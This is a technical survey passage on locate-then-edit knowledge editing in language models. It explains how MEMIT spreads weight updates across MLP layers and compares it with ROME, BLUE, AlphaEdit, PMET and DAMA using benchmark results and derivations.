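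## MEMIT: spreading factual edits over several MLP layers

Choosing layers for each prompt requires an extra component, such as a predictor or a gate. A weight edit can respond to the prompt without one, because the vector it adds depends on the MLP's input. MEMIT, Meng and colleagues' method, uses this dependence to give a model thousands of new facts at once. In GPT-J, it divides the change among the MLPs of layers 3 to 8.

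Researchers still use MEMIT's 2022 rule for dividing the change among layers. For example, *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) applies it to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model in which each token passes through only a few of the many small MLPs in a layer.

The method works like this:

1. Find a range of layers that matter for recalling facts.
2. For each new fact, find a change δ to the hidden state at the last of these layers that makes the model give the new answer.
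3. Change the MLP weights at the first layer of the range so that it supplies part of every δ.
4. Run the edited model again, measure how much of each δ is still missing, and repeat step 3 at the next layer.

### Finding the layers with causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find the hidden states that a model needs to recall a fact. They run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

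- In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and they store all its hidden states.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors for "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
- In the restored run, they add the same noise but set one hidden state back to its clean value.

The more the restored state raises the probability of "Seattle", the more that state matters for the answer. In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts. Restoring the hidden state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

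"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" chose which GPT-J layers to edit by restoring hidden states while keeping the MLP outputs at the subject's last token fixed at their corrupted values. If restoring a state has less effect when those outputs are fixed, the model needed those MLPs to make use of the state. Fixing the MLP outputs greatly weakened the effect of restoring early states, but the difference shrank after layer 8. Fixing the attention outputs instead made little difference. The paper chose layers 3 to 8, where the MLPs had the most influence.

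These averages are a poor guide to individual facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers with ROME, the single-layer method from the causal tracing paper. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing was also nearly useless for predicting the success of MEMIT edits at five layers.

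ROME achieved at least 96% of the possible rise in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last. Many of the facts seemed to be stored outside the edited layer, so an edit at one layer can apparently override information from other layers. This is evidence against the idea that a factual edit must span several layers to take effect.

Newer methods choose layers differently. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* that causal tracing finds layers that matter for the old answer, while the edit has to promote a new one. They compared how the two answers' ranks change from layer to layer, and as a result edited some high layers as well as low ones. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) chooses layers using gradients for both the old and the new answer.

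### The target change

MEMIT treats an MLP's output matrix W as a memory, with the internal vector k as the key and Wk as the stored value. On the last token of "Michael Jordan", the key encodes who the text is about, and the value contains the model's stored information about him. Editing the fact means changing W so that the same key retrieves a different value. Meng and colleagues average k over texts with different random words before the name, so that the key doesn't depend on one context.

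MEMIT then adds a vector δ to the hidden state h at layer 8, on the last token of the name, and uses gradient descent to adjust δ until the model completes the prompt with "baseball". The target state is z = h + δ, using the optimized δ.

The layers after layer 8 run normally during this search. If they weaken part of the change, gradient descent can make δ larger or change its direction. MEMIT therefore accounts for correction by these layers when it chooses δ, before it spreads the change across layers.

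Later layers may produce much of the edit's effect. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) broke down the new answer's logit by component in a model edited with MEMIT at layers 4 to 8. The edited MLPs contributed little directly. Most of the logit's increase came from attention in layers 17 to 22, which responded far more strongly than in the original model.

The search for δ takes large steps, with a learning rate of 0.5, and relies on a cap to keep δ from getting too long. Many later editors have the same weakness. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that these large steps leave the target states in Llama 3.1 8B with abnormal lengths despite the cap. Lowering the rate to 0.01 brought the lengths back into the normal range and worked better than a more elaborate method designed to stop MEMIT from overfitting. Some of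 the damage from an edit can therefore come from a bad target, however well the edit is spread across the layers.

### The least-squares update

Let the columns of K₀ be the keys a layer already handles, and the columns of M₀ their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training left the layer with the matrix W₀ that minimizes the total squared error between WK₀ and M₀. Setting the derivative to zero gives

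W₀K₀K₀ᵀ = M₀K₀ᵀ

Now add new facts with keys K₁ and values M₁. The edited matrix W₀ + Δ should minimize the error on the old and new facts together, so

(W₀ + Δ)(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = M₀K₀ᵀ + M₁K₁ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation removes the old values, which nobody knows:

Δ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = (M₁ − W₀K₁)K₁ᵀ

Write C₀ for K₀K₀ᵀ and R for M₁ − W₀K₁, the difference between the values the layer should return and those it returns now. Then

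Δ = R K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The old keys are unknown too, but the formula needs only C₀, which describes how strongly the layer uses each direction in the space of keys. Meng and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text as

C₀ = λ · E[kkᵀ]

where E[kkᵀ] is the average of kkᵀ over the samples.

C₀ makes the update smaller in directions where keys from ordinary text tend to be large. Suppose keys have two uncorrelated coordinates, with mean squares of 4 and 0.25 in ordinary text, and a new key is equally strong in both. The update then changes the weights for the second coordinate 16 times as much as those for the first. This limits the average change in the layer's output on ordinary text, but it doesn't protect any particular fact. If an edit makes the model say that Michael Jordan plays baseball, and Kobe Bryant's key is close to Jordan's, the model may say that Bryant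 plays baseball too.

λ works like the number of old keys that the new ones have to compete with. It is 15,000 for GPT-J. Raising it improved specificity and fluency but lowered efficacy and generalization, and the combined score peaked at around 10,000.

Because the update is a compromise, the layer doesn't fully return the value it was asked for. For a single fact with key k, the formula gives

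Δk = R · s/(1 + s), with s = kᵀC₀⁻¹k

The average of s over ordinary keys is the number of key dimensions divided by λ. GPT-J's keys have 16,384 dimensions, so s is about 1.1 and the layer makes just over half the requested change. This is only a rough guide because the keys of subject names aren't average keys.

ROME uses the same C₀ but requires the edited layer to output the new value exactly. For one fact at one layer with the same target, MEMIT's update is ROME's update multiplied by s/(1 + s).

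### Dividing the change over six layers

MEMIT starts at the lowest layer in the range. With L as the last edited layer, it asks layer l to supply

r = (z − h)/(L − l + 1)

where h is the current hidden state at layer L, after the edits so far. In GPT-J, layer 3 gets a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 gets everything left. This is a form of sequential re-estimation. For ranges with gaps between the edited layers, *MetaKE* (2026) divides by the number of edited layers still to come.

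The table shows the change requested from each layer, as a percentage of δ. The last column shows the case where only half of what each of the first five layers writes reaches layer 8.

| Layer | Share of the remaining gap | Every write arrives in full | First five arrive at half strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/6 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 16.7 | 18.3 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| 6 | 1/3 | 16.7 | 24.1 |
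| 7 | 1/2 | 16.7 | 30.1 |
| 8 | all | 16.7 | 45.1 |

If every write arrives in full, each layer supplies an equal share of δ. At half strength, layer 3 closes only a twelfth of the gap, leaving more for the later layers. Layer 8 must supply about 45% of δ, almost three times its equal share. Without recomputation, each layer would write a sixth of δ, and the total would reach only 58%.

Recomputation also prevents the opposite error. If the early writes arrived at double strength, they would close the gap by layer 7, leaving nothing to add at layer 8.

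So the rule protects the total but not the even division. Meng and colleagues spread the edit because earlier work had found that small weight changes are safer. If the size of a weight change is proportional to the requested write, splitting one write into six equal ones reduces the total squared size of the weight changes to a sixth. In the half-strength example, it falls only to 46%, so spreading has lost much of its advantage. *Hierarchical Orthogonal Residual Spread for Precise Massive Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) also objects that the rule ignores differences in the layers' importance, a criticism that the next section discusses.

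The layers between the write and layer 8 may counteract the edit, but a shortfall doesn't prove that they do, because the least-squares compromise can halve a write before it reaches any other layer.

This compromise gives spreading another advantage, because each later layer can make up part of the shortfall left by the earlier ones. If the write at every layer, including layer 8, arrives at half strength, the six layers together achieve 77% of δ, while a single layer achieves 50%.

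### Ten thousand edits at once

Meng and colleagues tested MEMIT on CounterFact, a collection of false facts such as Michael Jordan playing baseball. These are the results after 10,000 edits. The score combines efficacy, generalization and specificity. Fluency is n-gram entropy.

| | Score | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no edit | 22.4 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 |
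| GPT-J, ROME | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 85.8 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 |
| GPT-NeoX, no edit | 23.7 | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 | 620.4 |
| GPT-NeoX, MEMIT | 82.0 | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 606.4 |

MEMIT handled far more facts than earlier methods, which had managed at most a few dozen. It stored nearly all the new facts in GPT-J, and the model's text stayed about as varied as before. The main drawback was a drop of almost ten points in specificity. On 10,000 real facts, scored by whether the right answer was the model's top prediction, efficacy rose from 26.4% to 96.7%, and specificity hardly changed, going from 27.0% to 26.6%.

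ROME works very well on one fact at a time. In the ROME paper, it reached 99.9% efficacy, 99.1% generalization and 78.9% specificity on GPT-J. But its performance had begun to fall by 32 edits, and after 10,000 edits its scores were all close to 50%, which is what picking between the two answers at random would give.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of editing six layers instead of one, because the methods also differ in other ways. ROME inserts the facts one after another, and each update can disturb the facts already stored. MEMIT solves for all 10,000 together, so it can balance them against one another. ROME also stores every new value exactly, even when this requires a large change to the weights, while MEMIT allows an approximate fit. Measuring what the other five layers contribute would require testing a version of MEMIT that edits only one layer.

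### How much the extra layers help

In an appendix, Meng and colleagues compare five sets of layers, four within the range found by tracing and one near the end of the model. Using more layers improved efficacy, generalization and specificity, and editing the late layers worked considerably worse. An improvement in all three is good evidence for spreading the edit, because a stronger edit would normally lower specificity. But Meng and colleagues don't mention retuning λ for each set. With the same λ, smaller sets have fewer chances to close the gap, so they may have been at a disadvantage.

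Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, separated the update formula from the spreading rule. They ran both ROME and MEMIT at one layer and at several, on 1,000 facts edited one at a time. They also used a more stable implementation of ROME, because the original could make models collapse. These are the combined scores:

| | ROME, one layer | ROME, several | MEMIT, one layer | MEMIT, several |
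|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 89.57 | 89.93 | 89.51 | 89.87 |
| GPT-J | 92.34 | 92.35 | 92.34 | 92.31 |
| Llama-2 7B | 91.69 | 90.60 | 90.86 | 90.63 |

Spreading the edit over several layers made almost no difference to the score for single facts. On Llama-2, it raised MEMIT's generalization from 91.7% to 98.0% but lowered its specificity from 82.8% to 77.8%. A stronger edit at one layer might have had the same effect.

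MEMIT at one layer could edit up to 4,096 facts at once on GPT-J, 1,024 on GPT2-XL and 256 on Llama-2. For larger batches, editing more layers improved the results on the two GPT models but not on Llama-2. Gupta and colleagues took all their settings from earlier papers, so better tuning might change these limits.

Storage capacity is a likely reason for the benefit. A matrix can't map more keys to arbitrary values than a key has dimensions. GPT2-XL's keys have 6,400 dimensions, so one of its layers couldn't store 10,000 arbitrary facts exactly, even if it had no old knowledge to protect. But capacity can't be the only limit, since Llama-2 has longer keys than GPT2-XL yet struggled with smaller batches.

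These results don't imply that later layers undo the edit. If later layers did undo it, spreading the edit across layers should help with one fact as well as with thousands.

Spreading an edit over several layers also shows no advantage in tests of whether newer models can reason with the edited fact. Ye and colleagues asked edited models chat questions whose answers depend on the new fact as one step, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 100. MEMIT scored 52.0 on Llama 3.1 8B, 57.6 on Mistral 7B and 60.8 on Qwen3.5-9B, while ROME scored 55.0, 64.6 and 65.8. The unedited Llama scored 3.4, so both methods taught the models something they could use. Earlier tests based on plain text completion had mostly failed to detect this. The two methods differ in more than the number of layers they edit, but ROME's higher scores on all three models make a large hidden benefit of spreading unlikely.

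Spreading an edit over several layers can also hide side effects from anyone who checks one layer at a time. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from* (2026), a change in the model's confidence appeared only when MEMIT's updates to five layers acted together.

### One subject or a whole concept

A factual edit works because it has a key. If k is the key for Michael Jordan and k′ the key for someone else, an edit about Jordan changes the value for the other person in proportion to kᵀC₀⁻¹k′, which is close to zero for an unrelated person. Meng and colleagues also note that changing a model's answer to who runs Apple doesn't change its answer to which company that person runs, so the reverse fact needs its own edit.

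But the key identifies the subject much better than it identifies the question. Ye and colleagues asked models edited with MEMIT other questions about the same subject. In 70% to 75% of cases, the models gave the newly inserted answer a higher probability than the correct one. For example, after an edit changing Jordan's sport to baseball, a model could rate "baseball" above the correct answer when asked where he was born. For the same question about a different subject, the rate was only 18% to 21%. ROME had the same problem, though less often (51% to 67%), so editing a single layer doesn't avoid it.

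A general concept such as gender has no single subject and therefore no single key. The edit has to work for professions and sentences that the researchers never included. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, call their method for this DAMA. They use prompts such as "The lifeguard laughed because", and find the values that would make the model continue with "he", "she" or "they". A regression method then finds the directions in the MLP's output that connect stereotyped professions with these values. DAMA removes those directions from the output matrix:

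W′ = (I − P)W

Here P projects onto the gender directions, 256 of 4,096 dimensions in LLaMA 7B. The researchers edit layers 21 to 29 in order. DAMA stops the MLP from writing along these directions for any key, whereas MEMIT adds a value for chosen keys. Unlike concept scrubbing, DAMA leaves alone what attention and the unedited MLPs write to the residual stream.

To measure bias, Limisiewicz and colleagues subtract the probability of "she" from that of "he" and fit

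P(he) − P(she) = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b

where x_s is how strongly people associate the word with men or women by stereotype, and x_f is the gender in the word's meaning. "Lifeguard" has x_s = 0.6 and x_f = 0. Ideally, an edit would bring a_s to zero and leave a_f alone. These are the results for LLaMA 7B:

| | Stereotype (a_s) | Factual gender (a_f) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.235 | 0.320 | 26.1 |
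| MEMIT | 0.209 | 0.282 | 26.1 |
| DAMA | −0.005 | 0.038 | 28.9 |

Both methods edited nine layers and used the same training data. MEMIT's target was a randomly chosen pronoun for each stereotyped prompt. The effect barely carried over to professions outside the training set, so editing many layers doesn't turn a factual edit into a conceptual one.

DAMA removed the stereotype from these predictions almost completely, but it also removed most of the factual signal, even though the researchers had excluded words with a gendered meaning from the training data. After "The boy stayed up because", the probability of "he" fell from 54% to 9%. In the 13B, 30B and 65B models, the stereotype coefficient fell by 45%, 60% and 26%, and the factual coefficient fell by 37%, 50% and 21%. The directions DAMA removes evidently carry both kinds of gender information, and removing them at more layers wouldn't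 separate the two.

DAMA helped less on other tasks. On a test of which person a pronoun refers to, the 7B model's accuracy was 40.3 percentage points higher on stereotypical sentences than on sentences that go against the stereotype. DAMA reduced this gap to 31.5 points.

Limisiewicz and colleagues also varied the number of layers edited, starting at a fixed layer and adding the ones above it. Each extra layer generally reduced bias further but raised perplexity. Editing the last two layers of the model, however, made both bias and perplexity worse. In the original model, the MLPs in those layers tend to counteract the stereotype, much as late MLPs suppress the top answer in the Hydra experiments, so DAMA was removing something that reduced the bias.

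## The case against equal shares: boundary-layer updates and long edit sequences

MEMIT computes one change at the last edited layer and assigns each edited layer a share of it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* that this division makes edits inaccurate. They propose editing only two layers, each with a change computed for that layer. Their argument against equal shares has gaps, but their method often works well, especially when a model receives many batches of edits one after another.

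### What one share can do

Li and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-J and GPT2-XL on 200 facts from CounterFact. One layer at a time, they added that layer's share of the change, δ/(L − l + 1), to the MLP's output and measured how much the new answer's probability rose. They changed the output directly instead of updating the weights, so a poor least-squares fit couldn't affect the result. The rise was close to 1 at the last layer, which gets all of δ, but below 0.7 at every other layer and below 0.1 at the first. When they ran a separate gradient search for each layer instead, the rise was close to 1 at every layer.

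But a single share isn't meant to change the answer alone. Llama's edits cover layers 4 to 8, so the first share is only a fifth of δ, and a probability doesn't rise in proportion to the change. Suppose the full δ raises the new answer's logit, relative to a single competing answer, from −5 to 5, and every share reaches the output without loss:

| Layer | Part of δ | Relative logit | Rise in probability |
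|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/5 | −3.0 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 1/4 | −2.5 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 1/3 | −1.7 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 8 | all | 5.0 | 0.99 |

So the pattern would appear even if dividing the edit across layers worked perfectly. The same objection applies to a test in which Li and colleagues updated only one layer's weights, using either its share of the edit or a change computed for that layer. The computed change had more than three times the efficacy on average, but it was a complete edit, while the share was only part of one.

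They also found that the further a layer is from the last one, the less its MLP output with a share added resembles its output with a computed change. Part of this decline again comes from the size of the shares. Suppose the original output is (1, 0) and the full change is (0, 2) by either method. Adding a fifth of the change gives (1, 0.4), while adding all of it gives (1, 2). The cosine between these outputs is only 0.75, although the two methods agree exactly on the direction of the change. The methods may also disagree on direction, because changes often rotate as they pass through layers, so a vector found for layer 8 may point the wrong way at layer 4. Comparing the changes without the original output would show how serious this disagreement is.

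Another of their experiments is more informative. They gave every layer its own search, starting from the lowest, and stopped each search once the loss at the model's output fell below 0.05. These are the average numbers of steps:

| Edited layer | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 16.37 | 8.43 | 1.71 | 0.32 | 0.10 | – |
| GPT-J | 10.47 | 1.68 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
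| Llama-3-8B | 25.0 | 11.10 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 | – |

After two updates, there was little left to optimize. This is good evidence that later layers don't undo these edits, because the loss depends on the model's final output, and more optimization would have remained if those layers regularly reversed the edits. The second layer still needed optimization, but that doesn't imply a reversal, because the least-squares update supplies only part of the requested change. On Llama, the first search also probably ran out of steps before reaching the threshold, since it averaged 25.0 steps, the usual limit for that model.

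### The error bound

Li and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. Let R^L be the change needed at the last layer L, and R^l* the change that layer l would need to make the edit alone. MEMIT's share is R^l = R^L/(L − l + 1). They show that the error in the layer's weight update is at most

(‖R^l* − R^L‖ + (L − l)‖R^L‖) · ‖Q‖

where Q is the part of the least-squares formula that depends on the keys. The factor L − l makes the error seem to grow steadily with distance from the last layer. But this term comes from the difference between the whole change and one share, which is

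R^L − R^L/(L − l + 1) = (L − l)/(L − l + 1) · R^L

The size of this difference is (L − l)/(L − l + 1) times ‖R^L‖, so it never exceeds ‖R^L‖. The published proof reaches this factor in its second-to-last step and then replaces it with the larger L − l. For Llama, the two versions compare as follows, in multiples of ‖R^L‖:

| Layer | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published distance term | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
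| Exact distance term | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |

The published term quadruples from layer 7 back to layer 4, while the exact one rises by 60%. Any further growth must come from ‖R^l* − R^L‖. Li and colleagues measured this term, using the separately computed changes as R^l*, and found that it grows with distance.

A more basic problem is that the bound counts the difference between a layer's share and a complete edit as error. Suppose every layer needs the same change and the five shares add up to it exactly. The bound still allows an error of 0.8‖R^L‖ at layer 4, although the total would be five times too large if all five layers made the complete edit.

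Li and colleagues also conclude that the error grows with the number of past edits, because the keys of those edits enter Q. But those keys are part of the matrix that the formula inverts, so adding them usually makes Q smaller. For example, with one-dimensional keys, a new key of 1 and an ordinary-text term of 4 give Q = 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2. Adding 5 for past keys lowers Q to 1/(4 + 1 + 5) = 0.1.

### BLUE: two layers and two full changes

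Li and colleagues propose BLUE (boundary layer update), which edits only the first and last of the layers that MEMIT would edit, 4 and 8 in Llama, and runs a separate search for each. The step counts above support making two updates, but those updates were at neighboring layers, so they don't explain why BLUE uses the first and last layers of that range. A separate test supports that choice, with layers 4 and 8 the best pair after 3,000 edits to Llama for all four editing methods tried.

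In the main experiment, each model received 2,000 CounterFact edits in 20 batches of 100. AlphaEdit, explained below, keeps MEMIT's layers but restricts the weight updates.

| | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 | 635 |
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 437 |
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT with BLUE | 99.6 | 94.1 | 83.8 | 626 |
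| Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 622 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit with BLUE | 99.9 | 97.3 | 75.2 | 625 |
| GPT-J, no edit | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 | 622 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 | 546 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT with BLUE | 99.7 | 96.9 | 74.6 | 621 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 | 619 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit with BLUE | 99.8 | 97.1 | 75.2 | 621 |

On Llama, plain MEMIT badly damaged the model, but with BLUE the edited model stored nearly all the facts and still wrote varied text. Specificity rose as well, so a stronger edit alone can't explain the improvement. The gains on GPT-J were smaller, mostly in specificity and fluency, because plain MEMIT already stored almost all the facts.

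Differences in code could account for part of the gap, because Li and colleagues copied the scores for plain MEMIT and AlphaEdit from the AlphaEdit paper instead of rerunning the methods. Their Llama scores for MEMIT with BLUE also match those for PMET with BLUE to two decimals on all five CounterFact measures, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. The larger Llama-2-13B stayed damaged even with BLUE. Adding BLUE to MEMIT moved fluency from 378 to 384 and specificity from 41.5% to 41.3%, so something other than equal shares must have damaged that model.

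### AlphaEdit: the same shares with protected keys

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the equal shares. On Llama, it edits all five layers from 4 to 8, as MEMIT does, and the edited model's reported fluency is 622, close to the unedited model's 635.

MEMIT's update is a compromise between the new facts and the keys K₀ from ordinary text. AlphaEdit instead forbids changes that would affect those keys. Fang and colleagues break K₀K₀ᵀ down into its eigenvectors and keep only those with eigenvalues below 0.01, the directions that ordinary keys hardly use. These span (approximately) the null space of K₀. With P as the projection onto this space, the layer's new matrix is W + ΔP. Since PK₀ is almost zero,

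(W + ΔP)K₀ ≈ WK₀

and the layer's outputs for ordinary text barely change. Within the allowed directions, AlphaEdit picks the Δ that minimizes

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − M₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²

where K₁ and M₁ are the new keys and values and K_p holds the keys of earlier edits. The three terms fit the new facts, keep the update small and protect the earlier edits. MEMIT also makes smaller changes in directions that ordinary keys use heavily, but small changes can add up over many batches. AlphaEdit removes them almost completely.

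Because AlphaEdit prevents most of the damage without changing the shares, the damage on these models seems to come mainly from updates that disturb the outputs for ordinary text. Consistent with this explanation, BLUE helped MEMIT more than it helped AlphaEdit. Li and colleagues report that adding BLUE improved MEMIT's results by an average of 130% on Llama, 17% on GPT2-XL and 7% on GPT-J, but improved AlphaEdit's by only 2.5%, 4.0% and 0.03%. The choice of layers and shares may still matter, because BLUE raised AlphaEdit's specificity on Llama from 67.9% to 75.2%, although Li and colleagues also changed one of AlphaEdit's settings for this combination.

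The protection covers only directions that appear in the sample of ordinary text. In *Moir* (2026), AlphaEdit with keys from Wikipedia text reduced Qwen3's scores on math and coding tests almost to zero. A different sample kept both scores near normal. The choice of sample made no such difference on Llama 3 or OLMo 2.

The fluency figure is also less certain than it looks. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the efficacy, generalization and specificity results after 2,000 edits, but measured Llama's fluency at 569 both before and after editing. They found a likely fault in the released code for generating text. Replacing that code seemed to fix the unedited model's output, but the edited model's text was still incoherent. N-gram entropy is not a reliable test of coherence because a jumble of words also scores well on it.

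AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Gemma-2-2B, where efficacy reached only 45%. Gemma-2 normalizes the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, so the model may rescale what the edit writes. Phi-3 scored 49% after editing, but its score before any edit was already 46%, far above the other models' starting scores, which suggests a problem with the test.

### How damage builds up

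In an early study of long edit sequences, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) inserted facts one after another into GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They found that both ROME and MEMIT damaged the models in two phases. With ROME, new edits kept working at first, but specificity declined, and the model slowly forgot earlier edits and got worse at ordinary language tasks. Then, between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single update disabled the model, which forgot nearly all the earlier edits and could no longer learn new ones. On average, these disabling edits moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits. Some of this may be specific to ROME's original, less stable code.

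Even one edit can disturb facts it wasn't meant to change. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on made-up entities arranged in rings, and the model's hidden states formed rings too. Changing one entity's neighbor distorted the whole ring, more so when the new neighbor was further from the old one. They saw similar effects for the days of the week in pretrained Llama and Mamba models. This could explain the gradual phase, but it has nothing to do with shares, since the edits used ROME.

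Newer methods protect the keys of past edits. Without this protection, editors of this family typically corrupt a model within a few hundred edits made one at a time, according to *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026).

AlphaEdit has this protection and lasts longer, but it also degrades. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, Suresh and Hariharan measured 69% efficacy and 53% specificity, close to the 73% and 53% that Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) had found in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*. Llama's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 in the reproduction. Suresh and Hariharan also report that efficacy collapsed to 48–49% on all four models at 5,000 edits. But GPT-J was back at 97.8% by 10,000, and more editing shouldn't restore thousands of lost facts, so the 5,000-edit runs may have been faulty.

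### Growing weights

Repeated edits also increase the norms of the edited weight matrices. In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025), the norm of GPT2-XL's edited matrices rose under all four editing methods tested, while the other matrices stayed the same. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues applied up to 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B and found that the norms grew more than tenfold with MEMIT and doubled with AlphaEdit.

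They argue that growth helps the edits succeed at the expense of the rest of the model. Larger matrices write longer vectors to the residual stream, and the normalization before later computations then shrinks the relative contribution of all the other parts. Before editing, layer 8's MLP supplied about 1% of the summed length of all attention and MLP outputs. Its share rose to 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT. MEMIT's five edited layers together supplied 85%, an imbalance that can't be seen by looking at any single update.

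*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) derives exponential growth of the squared norm. In the simplest case, an update stores one fact exactly and ignores ordinary keys. If k is the fact's key, v_old the current value and v_new the new one, then

‖W_new‖² = ‖W_old‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²)/‖k‖²

The matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. Since v_old is W_old·k, a larger matrix also produces longer old values. If each new value is 10% longer than the one it replaces, for example, each edit adds roughly a fixed fraction of the current squared norm, and the growth is exponential. If the new values had a fixed length, growth would stop once the old values reached that length. The search for the target value, which determines its length, may therefore do as much harm as the weight update.

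This argument favors equal shares. If the change is at right angles to the old weights, their squared norm grows by the square of the change's size, so dividing the change over several layers slows the total growth. By the same reasoning, BLUE's two full changes should make the weights grow faster than MEMIT's shares do. Li and colleagues don't report weight norms, so it is unclear whether this happened.

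ENCORE, the remedy from Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, leaves the division over layers alone. It adds a penalty on the distance between the edited and original weights, and stops the search for δ as soon as the new answer is the most probable one. These are the results for Llama-3-8B after 10,000 edits in batches of 100:

| | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
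| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 373 |
| With early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 561 |
| With the weight penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 | 367 |
| With both (ENCORE) | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 | 524 |

The penalty preserved most of the facts but not the fluency, while early stopping did the reverse. Overconfident targets and growing weights therefore seem to cause different kinds of damage.

Other researchers look at how much the matrix stretches vectors in different directions, as well as at its overall size, or norm. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) tracked the condition number, the ratio between the most and the least that a matrix can stretch a vector. When it is high, small errors in some inputs can become large errors in the output. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) found that adding updates raises both the norm and the condition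 number, and proposed multiplying the matrix by orthogonal matrices instead, which changes neither. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), the norm rose from 105.5 to 20,946.7 under an unprotected method, and protecting the matrix's dominant directions greatly reduced this growth.

### Unequal shares

PMET, a variant of MEMIT, still edits all the layers but divides the remaining gap by √(L − l + 1) instead of L − l + 1. In Llama, this raises layer 4's target share of the change from 20% to 45%. If every layer met its target, layers 4 to 8 would contribute 45%, 28%, 16%, 8% and 3%, so most of the edit would happen in the first two edited layers.

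In Li and colleagues' test of 2,000 sequential edits, PMET reached 99.5% efficacy, 76.1% specificity and a fluency of 620 on Llama, where plain MEMIT collapsed. Editing five layers in a long sequence can therefore work without AlphaEdit's constraint. But this result doesn't isolate the effect of the square-root rule, because PMET also finds its targets differently, by optimizing changes to the attention and MLP outputs together.

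The square-root rule still depends only on a layer's position, so it is open to the same objection as equal shares, that it ignores how important each layer is. Importance is hard to measure, though, and causal tracing turned out to be a poor guide to it.

### Why more layers helped in one large batch

Meng and colleagues found that editing more layers improved MEMIT when they inserted 10,000 facts at once, whereas BLUE does better with two layers than with five or six. The results differ partly because Meng and colleagues varied how many layers shared one change, while BLUE uses fewer layers but gives each one a full change.

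Suppose each layer achieves half of its requested change, all the changes point in the same direction, and each request takes the earlier edits into account. The last column sums the squared sizes of the requested changes, with δ set to 1, as a rough measure of how much the weights must change.

| Rule | Part of δ achieved | Total squared request |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 50% | 1.00 |
| Two layers, equal shares | 63% | 0.81 |
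| Two layers, full change at each | 75% | 1.25 |
| Five layers, equal shares | 75% | 0.51 |
| Five layers, square-root shares | 87% | 0.62 |

Meng and colleagues found that spreading an edit in equal shares over more layers brings it closer to its target with smaller weight changes. Two full changes bring the edit just as close to its target as five equal shares, but their total squared request is more than twice as large, which should put other facts at greater risk.

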